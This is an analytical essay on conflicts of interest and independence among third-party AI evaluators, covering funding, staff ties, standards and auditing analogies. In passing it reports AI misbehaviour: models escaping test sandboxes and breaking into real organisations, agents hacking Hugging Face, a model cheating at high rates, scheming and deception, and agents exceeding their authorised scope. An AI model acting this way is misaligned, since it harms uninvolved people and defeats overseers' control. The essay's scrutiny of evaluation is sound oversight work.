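Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for their pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the devices and workspace. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. An evaluator that relies on fees has to worry about its next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in his CNBC interview whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman of Fathom worries that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue will start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

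Relying on donations doesn't remove every financial interest. Sacks, by then out of government, was among the critics who questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR's rule about companies and executives wouldn't exclude a donor who owned shares in a developer. It isn't obvious which way such ties would push an evaluator. A donor with shares in Anthropic would profit from a reassuring report, while a donor motivated by fear of AI might prefer an alarming one. Sacks has suggested both that evaluators exaggerate the dangers and that METR is too close to a company it examines. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over its risk report is some evidence against simple favouritism, though METR accepted the company's main conclusion.

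### When the evaluator is also a business partner

Accenture has much stronger commercial ties to a developer it examines. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, nearly three times the commitments METR had announced in August.

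Accenture and Anthropic already had a partnership, announced in December 2025. According to Anthropic at the time, they formed a joint business group, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models, and agreed to develop products for banks, hospitals and governments. Anthropic also called Accenture's use of its coding tool its largest deployment ever. If Faculty found Claude unsafe for banks, it would be criticising something its parent company, Accenture, sells to them.

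What would happen to Faculty's evaluators if they upset Anthropic matters more than whether Accenture is big enough to afford losing Anthropic's business. Size didn't protect Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron while also earning millions from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case to warn against financial dependence in AI. Enron's fees came to roughly $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered a great deal to the partners and the local office that served Enron.

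Faculty may still do good work. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, which may help it find problems that a small research group would miss. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and thinks that in the long term the money should come from governments or a shared pool.

The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, according to a second-hand account relayed by Mowshowitz. OpenAI then named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If the report is right, the refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders value their independence, but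 it also means the owners know that a developer they are assessing might pay a great deal for the company. Neither OpenAI's reported interest nor Anthropic's investment shows that either developer has any control over Goodfire's findings.

| Evaluator and developer | Who pays for the work | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Free model access; links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to critics |
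| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Parent company sells and uses Claude |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | OpenAI approves the staff who take part |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it; Anthropic invested in it |

### Staff who move between the two sides

People who can test advanced models often learned how at a developer. Barnes, for example, had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. Outside experts also move to developers, which can pay far more. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) puts median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000 to $124,000, and says an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times as much. Hashim thinks inside access to a developer may tempt outside experts even more than the pay. He compares the result to the revolving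 door between regulators and the industries they police.

A former employee may have friends at the company and, more problematically, own shares in it. Koivula and Tlaie note that staff usually have to wait before they can sell their shares, so an evaluator who left a developer recently may still profit from its success. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer also has an incentive to favor it, even without a job offer.

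Bak-Coleman, a critic of the field's independence rules, gives several examples, from 2026 and earlier, of ties between evaluators and the developers they assess. One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. A METR member who had left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. A Transluce evaluation of GPT-4o had an author who had previously consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any of these ties changed a finding, but a reader would still want to know about them, particularly the job talks.

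A ban on anyone with experience at a developer would be too broad, because it would exclude many of the people who know where to look. For past employment, disclosure and a rule against holding shares would deal with most of the problem. Current job talks are easier to handle, because the evaluator could leave that one project with little disruption to METR. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology already take a middle course, letting an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

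Developers worry that evaluators who move between companies will take secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That might protect trade secrets, but it would make each embedded evaluator's work depend on a single developer.

### The open letter and the AEF-1 standard

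Evaluators have tried to write their own rules on independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, the Forum published an open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed at first, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the total later passed 200.

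The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for all leading developers to admit outside evaluators on five conditions. Several current arrangements do not meet them.

| Condition in the letter | What it involves | An arrangement that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership or control by a leading developer, no other significant business with one, no reward that depends on the findings, and full editorial control | Accenture's other business with Anthropic |
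| Several viewpoints | More than one evaluator, and freedom to report disagreements among evaluators or with employees | Limits on what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI's staff |
| Transparency | Disclosure of methods, findings, access and terms; narrow redactions with a time limit; direct contact with the company's board | The ban on Transluce publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models |
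| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report | Anthropic's direct funding of Faculty |
| Access | The same as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, with private conversations | OpenAI's list of employees approved to talk to Apollo |

Many of the signatories work for evaluators, including Transluce and METR, so they have an interest in rules that would exclude a large commercial competitor. But the rule against other business is normal for auditors, and the signatories also include academics with no obvious stake in who wins the contracts.

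The fourth condition protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an evaluator will learn less if staff think that talking to it could get them fired.

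AEF-1, a general standard for third-party evaluations, requires that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It also requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares, and its checklist covers whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use the standard, and Transluce plans to report the terms of its OpenAI pilot under it.

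Bak-Coleman has found gaps in these rules. The employment question covers only the present, so an evaluator can truthfully answer "no" a week after leaving the developer or a week before joining it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. The rule on control applies only to control by the developer under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking the rule. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence an evaluator, and that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

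A question about the past few years and any current job talks would easily close the first gap. The second gap is smaller than it sounds, because evaluators must still disclose shares that a competitor owns in them. Some evaluators also disclose more than the checklist requires. METR seems to have disclosed the job talks with Anthropic, since Bak-Coleman's link for them goes to a section of METR's own report on how it carried out the assessment. But readers shouldn't have to rely on evaluators to volunteer such facts, especially evaluators less careful than METR.

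AEF-1 also sets rules for the people who wrote it, which resembles Chowdhury's complaint that developers grade their own tests. An outside body could set the rules instead. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent external evaluators should be, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop's report. For now, a company that hires an evaluator with undisclosed ties breaks no enforceable Forum rule.

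### What changed when companies stopped choosing their auditors

Other industries offer better evidence about conflicts of interest than AI does. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which already required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The researchers and the regulator compared this system with a reformed one across 473 plants.

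Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Auditors in the control group, who worked under the old system, reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more honestly under the new rules, so their errors under the old system can't have come only from a lack of skill.

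The repeat measurements show how a small number of checks can deter dishonesty. Suppose the second team rechecks a random share q of an auditor's readings, and the auditor has falsified k of them. The chance that the team rechecks at least one false reading is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If the team rechecks one reading in five, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. The trial can't clearly show how much the rechecks contributed, because the researchers also changed who chose the auditor and where the money came from.

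A study of credit ratings isolates the effect of payment better, but without random assignment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares two American agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until 1974.

When investors paid for its ratings, S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect larger fees or because the bond was of lower quality. A general change in the economy or in S&P's methods is therefore a less likely explanation. The pattern suggests that the source of the money affected the ratings, though it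 doesn't prove that the later ratings were wrong, since S&P may have been too harsh before.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

In AI, as in Gujarat's old system, the company being examined usually chooses its examiner. Under the American laws and bills, it would still do so even where an audit is compulsory. A public body could instead assign an evaluator from an approved list. It would have to choose among the groups that know the subject, since assigning SecureBio to study scheming, for example, would not be useful.

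Paying evaluators from a central pool would help with those who charge developers, such as Faculty, but would make less difference to METR, which already takes no fee. A developer can still reward or punish METR by changing how much access it gets. METR and Redwood admitted to feeling this pressure when they wrote their Hugging Face report, although OpenAI paid METR nothing for the work. The Gujarat trial offers little guidance on access, because auditors there didn't need a plant's invitation once the researchers had assigned them.

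Repeat measurements could be the most useful reform to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, under the same conditions. Reuel and colleagues found that a second party rarely reports a score. The developer would have to keep the tested version available and pay for, or at least permit, more computing, but a sample would cost much less than a complete second evaluation.

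Other features of the trial are harder to apply to AI evaluation. A particle reading has a correct value within the limits of the instrument, and the law set the maximum allowed. But two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model might commit sabotage, even after reading the same transcripts, so it would be hard to decide which one had earned a bonus for accuracy. A repeat test would work much better for measures such as a score on a fixed set of hacking tasks.

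The plants' response also depended on the regulator, which could penalise the worst polluters once it had accurate reports. Most AI evaluators report to a developer or the public, and few of their readers can order a developer to act. More honest reports might therefore improve what officials know without changing developers' behaviour as much as they changed the plants'. The trial also compared hundreds of plants, whereas there are too few leading AI companies for a randomised trial to show much.

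### When evaluators get it wrong

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, damaged its standing by disclosing a funder too late. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know OpenAI was involved.

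Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised orally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a set that OpenAI couldn't see. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI's own test in December had produced a higher score, but it used a different version of the model, a different computing budget and a different set of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

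The episode did little visible harm to the benchmark's use. OpenAI still reported FrontierMath scores when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch has since described OpenAI's funding and access openly. The mathematics was sound, so in Cash and colleagues' terms, Epoch failed on legitimacy rather than credibility. But the failure made the original 25% score harder to believe, because readers had to wonder what OpenAI had done with the solutions. Disclosing the funding and access in November would have harmed Epoch much less.

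LM Arena is a popular leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In 2025, researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities accused it of letting large developers test many versions of a model in private and withhold the weaker scores, according to BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis” in the field*. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

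Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody manipulates votes. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. A small developer that submitted one version would not get this boost. The versions probably did differ in quality, so some of the top score's lead would have reflected a better model.

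LM Arena denied treating developers unfairly, listed what it considered factual errors in the paper and pointed out that its policy on private testing had been public for some time. It had already changed its rules after Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to please voters and differed from the one Meta released. The critics had an interest too, since Cohere's models compete on the same leaderboard. That is a reason to check their analysis, but choosing the best of several scores tends to inflate the result regardless of the critics' interests.

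In 2026 evaluators made errors that affected people outside the field. Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests with Irregular in environments that were supposed to have no internet connection but were misconfigured. Claude models got out and broke into the systems of three real organisations. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. A test that can't contain the model fails at its most basic task and harms people who never agreed to take part.

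Anthropic disclosed the breaches that month, and METR began to investigate them. Irregular's reputation with developers seems to have survived, since it went on to publish an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. That is weak evidence of its standing with anyone else, because developers have few specialist firms to choose from and may keep using one after a serious mistake. A regulator would first want to know how the firm now checks that a test environment is closed.

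AISI had its own failure in July, when agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations. Unlike the agents in the Anthropic tests, these had internet access by design, so the weakness was in the instructions and supervision rather than in the containment. AISI reviewed every run and counted the unsanctioned actions. Its later supply-chain test of Astra was a simulation.

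OpenAI published results from that test in September, so AISI evidently kept its working relationship with at least one of the developers involved. A minister might reasonably judge AISI more harshly, because it advises the government on how to keep AI agents under control and failed to control the agents in its own test. AISI's detailed count of what went wrong helps its credibility, since an official can use it to check whether the next set of runs goes better.

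## Does the small number of developers limit evaluators' authority?

An evaluator can't test a closed model unless the developer gives it access, and only a few companies own the most advanced closed models. If one of them objects to a finding and stops cooperating, the evaluator may lose much of its work, so it has a reason to be lenient with all of them.

METR's partnerships with AI developers are concentrated in two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. METR lists 22 risk assessments published between March 2023 and September 2026, and describes 19 as partnerships. Every partnership involved at least one of the two companies. OpenAI took part in 12 and Anthropic in 10, including three that involved both. The other three assessments covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and no company was involved.

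The argument applies differently to different kinds of authority. Few evaluators have legal authority, the power to demand access or order a change, so most have none to lose by offending a developer. The authority of expertise comes from a record of being right, and a finding that is awkward for a developer can increase it if the finding holds up. An evaluator has practical effect when someone decides differently because of its findings. If a developer excluded an evaluator, the evaluator's expertise would decline gradually as its knowledge went out of date, but it would immediately lose most of its practical effect on that developer.

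### What one refusal would cost

The size of the threat depends on how likely exclusion is and how much work the evaluator would lose:

expected loss = chance of exclusion × that developer's share of the evaluator's work

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a critical report carries a 20% chance of exclusion and that the evaluator divides its work equally among the developers.

| Situation | Chance of exclusion | Share of work at stake | Expected loss |
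|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers, each deciding alone | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Twenty developers, each deciding alone | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Four developers acting together | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Four developers and a law that forbids exclusion | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Over a longer period, having few developers also makes a large loss of work more likely. If the evaluator published a critical report on every developer, it would expect to lose 20% of its work whether there were four developers or twenty. But the chance of losing at least half would be about 18% with four developers and only 0.3% with twenty. A small nonprofit with salaries to pay would probably worry more about losing half its work than about the average loss.

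The developers could act together without a formal agreement. One might stop working with an evaluator, and the others might then decide that working with that evaluator was not worth the effort. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

The last row of the table overstates what a law could do. A developer required to give an evaluator access could still answer slowly or offer four days instead of twenty, so the law would also need to set minimum terms. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, suggested compelling companies to accept outside investigations once an incident passes a set level of severity, using the US body that investigates transport accidents as a model. Such a rule would protect access after a serious incident but wouldn't help an evaluator that wanted to test a model beforehand.

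METR is at greater risk than the evaluator in the example. OpenAI took part in 55% of the assessments on METR's list, so a 20% chance of being excluded by OpenAI would mean an expected loss of 11% of those assessments. This estimate is rough because the list counts a short review and a four-company study equally, and METR also does research that doesn't need a developer's invitation.

The formula uses a fixed chance that a developer will exclude an evaluator, but an evaluator can reduce that chance by writing a gentler report. If evaluators did this routinely, developers would not need to exclude anyone, and the public would lose information without seeing a dispute. A lack of exclusions therefore can't refute the argument, and evidence about what evaluators leave out of their reports is more useful.

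### What METR left out

METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this reliance influenced its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. It was one reason METR let the companies leave the pilot silently.

The relationships also affected how METR handled redactions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting and told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a specific note.

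METR sometimes held back unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. Cutting such claims is reasonable, but METR doesn't say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. If it didn't, the report could slightly favour the companies even if every sentence in it was true.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This may have hindered regulators more than the missing claims did. An official with a small staff would want to know which of the four companies monitored its agents worst, and few outsiders had seen enough to answer.

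METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing it has disclosed suggests that a company got a main finding changed. Its admissions are easy to believe because they are unflattering, but they don't show how much readers lost. A reader who commented on METR's post concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems fair for early 2026, when a company could probably have skipped the pilot with few consequences.

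METR didn't get the better terms of that pilot in its next work with OpenAI. None of the four companies could veto the Frontier Risk Report in May, but in June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the post before publication. The post still reported Sol's unusually high rate of cheating, so the approval requirement evidently didn't prevent criticism, though readers can't tell whether it softened any.

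In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Even if evaluators can write with complete independence about the period they are given, they can miss something important that happened before it.

### Chosen reviewers and shared ideas

Developers usually choose their evaluators, and some evaluators advertise for the work. In *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally...*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the safety analysis it reviewed, and invited people at other AI companies to get in touch if they wanted a similar review. The offer isn't improper, but a company with something to hide is unlikely to accept it, so published reviews probably make the industry look more careful than reviews of randomly chosen companies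 would.

The two sides also share people. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist when he investigated OpenAI as a contractor for METR, which later hired him. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who later joined OpenAI, led a paper on the value of monitoring a model's chain of thought. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

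The idea in that paper now matters a great deal to evaluators. METR relied partly on readable reasoning when it judged how well companies could catch a misbehaving agent. If that reasoning reveals less than developers and evaluators think, they could all make the same mistake at the same time. This could happen even if no one feared exclusion, and having twenty developers wouldn't prevent it if they all hired from the same small community.

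### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute is over whether OpenAI dismissed them for mishandling secrets or for working closely with outsiders and speaking up about safety.

The Wall Street Journal traced the events to the summer, when Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that lead models to write down less of their reasoning. Balesni shared it in an OpenAI chat channel, and by August he and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt the text. Korbak, OpenAI's contact for the Hugging Face investigators, was meanwhile in touch with Greenblatt about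 that work, partly through the messaging app Signal.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting confused. Within weeks the company began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in the article.

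OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company's research leaders said they had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described and that OpenAI doesn't dismiss anyone for raising concerns, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

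The researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Balesni says a manager told him on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job", The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

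Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The researchers want to clear their names, and OpenAI may have legal reasons to keep its evidence private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz noted that "mishandling" information could describe anything from a pretext to a breach that left the company no choice. In either case, he expected the dismissals to discourage people from speaking.

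The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI chose METR in November as one of its embedded assessors, though with narrower access than METR had proposed. The case is therefore weak evidence that developers exclude critical evaluators, but better evidence that a developer can pressure its own staff and so affect what an evaluator learns.

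The reports that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to evaluators are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with OpenAI. But the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing it themselves. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Its November terms with Apollo are clear for that project but restrictive, since they limit confidential conversations to approved employees.

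### Criticism that didn't end in exclusion

METR has published several findings that OpenAI or Anthropic could have resented, and both companies went on to work with it.

| What METR reported | Date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| New weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring | March 2026 | Anthropic gave METR roughly employee-level access in October |
| Significant flaws in Anthropic's argument about automated research | May 2026 | The October agreement also removed Anthropic's veto |
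| An unusually high rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in |
| How OpenAI's agents coordinated that attack | August 2026 | OpenAI chose METR as an embedded assessor in November |
| Flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring agents | October 2026 | OpenAI preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitors |

The work in March was particularly adversarial because METR was trying to defeat Anthropic's defences. METR was just as outspoken in public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that, by the time METR called for independent investigations after the Hugging Face attack, it had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had defied users, escaped test environments or faked results.

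This record makes it hard to believe that serious criticism always leads to exclusion. But METR may have softened some of the criticism first, as it says it has sometimes done. METR is also the evaluator that a developer would find hardest to drop quietly. A less famous group might stop receiving invitations without anyone outside knowing why.

### Pressure and bargaining power

Developers needed outside evaluators much more after July than before. CNBC reported in October that the evaluators had been in a relatively quiet part of the industry two months earlier, and that the industry was now asking them to rescue it. OpenAI linked its November assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord, which ITPro took as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act. Excluding METR then would have made OpenAI look as if it had something to hide. But this protection from exclusion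 depends on public attention, so evaluators would be unwise to rely on it when public interest fades.

Rivalry also helped. OpenAI's promise to embed evaluators followed Anthropic's, and Anthropic's later agreement with METR gave critics a standard for judging OpenAI's. Two competing companies can be enough to create this pressure. With twenty developers, a company with poor terms might more easily avoid notice.

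Rival developers might also replace some outside evaluation by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to do this, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Each has the skill and money to test well, and a commercial reason to find the other's faults. But each could also retaliate for a harsh report with one of its own, so both might come to soften their reports.

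Some developers have supported making outside review compulsory. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters in September that he had met a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on AI oversight, to back its requirement for licensed evaluators. A company that feared all independent criticism would have little reason to do this, unless it expected to find the final version of the law acceptable.

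A small number of developers is also easier to evaluate. A team that spent 20 business days on each developer could cover four in 80 days, but it would need 400 days, more than a year and a half of work, to cover twenty. METR's pilot assessed four of the leading companies in about a month. If there were twenty such companies, a group of METR's size would have to skip many of them or examine each very briefly.

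There are also few capable evaluators, which should give them some bargaining power with a developer that wants a credible investigation of rogue agents. METR relies on donations, so it could turn down an offer without losing income. Evaluators could also agree on minimum terms, as many of them did in the September open letter.

If a developer and an evaluator fail to agree, the evaluator still loses more. Without a law that requires a test, the developer can release its model anyway, while the evaluator has nothing to test. In an earlier online discussion, someone at METR argued that developers' willingness to share access was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. By late 2026 a developer could lose some public trust by releasing an untested model, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

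### Did outside findings change decisions?

Access and published findings matter only if somebody acts on the findings. A finding may come just before a decision without causing it, so it helps to consider what the developer already knew and what else was pushing it toward that decision.

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version instead. Anthropic's own testers had seen similar problems at about the same time, and the company said further training had largely fixed them. Apollo's advice may have added urgency, but Anthropic would probably have fixed the model without it. The advice didn't end the relationship, and Apollo later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

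Government testing provides a clearer example of an evaluator's report leading to a fix. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI, the US institute, had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. They could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day of hearing about them. The speed and precision of the response make it very likely that the report caused the fix.

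It was also an easy case, because the flaws were specific, the repair was quick, and OpenAI's customers would have been angry if criminals had found the flaws first. The case doesn't show what a developer would do about a finding that called for months of delay.

METR's questions had a different kind of effect in 2025, when they led Anthropic to re-examine how it had trained its models and correct its risk report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that METR and Redwood's assessment informed the company's own analysis. That is good evidence that the assessment influenced how OpenAI understood the attack, but much weaker evidence that it influenced which safeguards OpenAI then chose, because the security firm CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI on those.

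OpenAI based its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, so the decision is evidence for the value of a developer's own testing. Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported it on 28 September 2026, the same day that AISI announced a high rate of simulated supply-chain attacks by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Both models had exceeded their instructions, but the shared date is a coincidence. OpenAI had known about AISI's work for weeks, since OpenAI had published some of the results on 3 September. Those results may have made OpenAI more alert to the problem.

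The August report on the Hugging Face attack may have had its largest effect through public reaction. The Wall Street Journal credited it with laying the groundwork for the first great national panic over AI safety. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, said the report shocked him, and he resigned days later with a warning that spread widely. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the idea of pacing advanced AI research and promised to embed evaluators.

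Coxon's words are direct evidence for the first link in that chain. The later links are less certain because the attack itself was alarming, OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR, and employees at several developers had been calling for a slowdown since July. METR's report probably made the reaction stronger and better informed, but there would have been some reaction without it.

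### The FTC and the state attorneys general

Government investigations are another test of practical effect, and the dates rule out some simpler explanations. METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Official action | Could the August report have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summer, before 21 July | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began its inquiry | No |
| By 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records | No |
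| 24 August | Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI | No |
| Early September | News emerged of a California investigation | Possibly, but the state was already involved |
| October | The FTC and California sent OpenAI subpoenas | Possibly |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | Possibly |

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, began its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, so the incident can't have prompted it. METR's Frontier Risk Report and its account of Sol's cheating were already public by then, but nothing released about the inquiry connects it to either. The FTC then issued subpoenas in October that covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Evaluators'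 reports could help the agency compare what companies promised with what their models did, but nobody has shown that it used them that way.

The states also moved quickly. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports a letter, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports a subpoena. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's disclosures were enough to prompt both, which came before METR had published anything about the attack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, quotes Bonta as saying his office had been engaged "since the start".

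The content of California's lawsuit gives better clues than its date. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He also alleges in the complaint that about 700 agents were involved in the Hugging Face attack, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). METR had already reported the same figure using OpenAI's records, so the state could have got it from either METR or OpenAI.

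Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta, who could threaten legal action, learned something that invited evaluators had not. The figure is OpenAI's own count of times it lost control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

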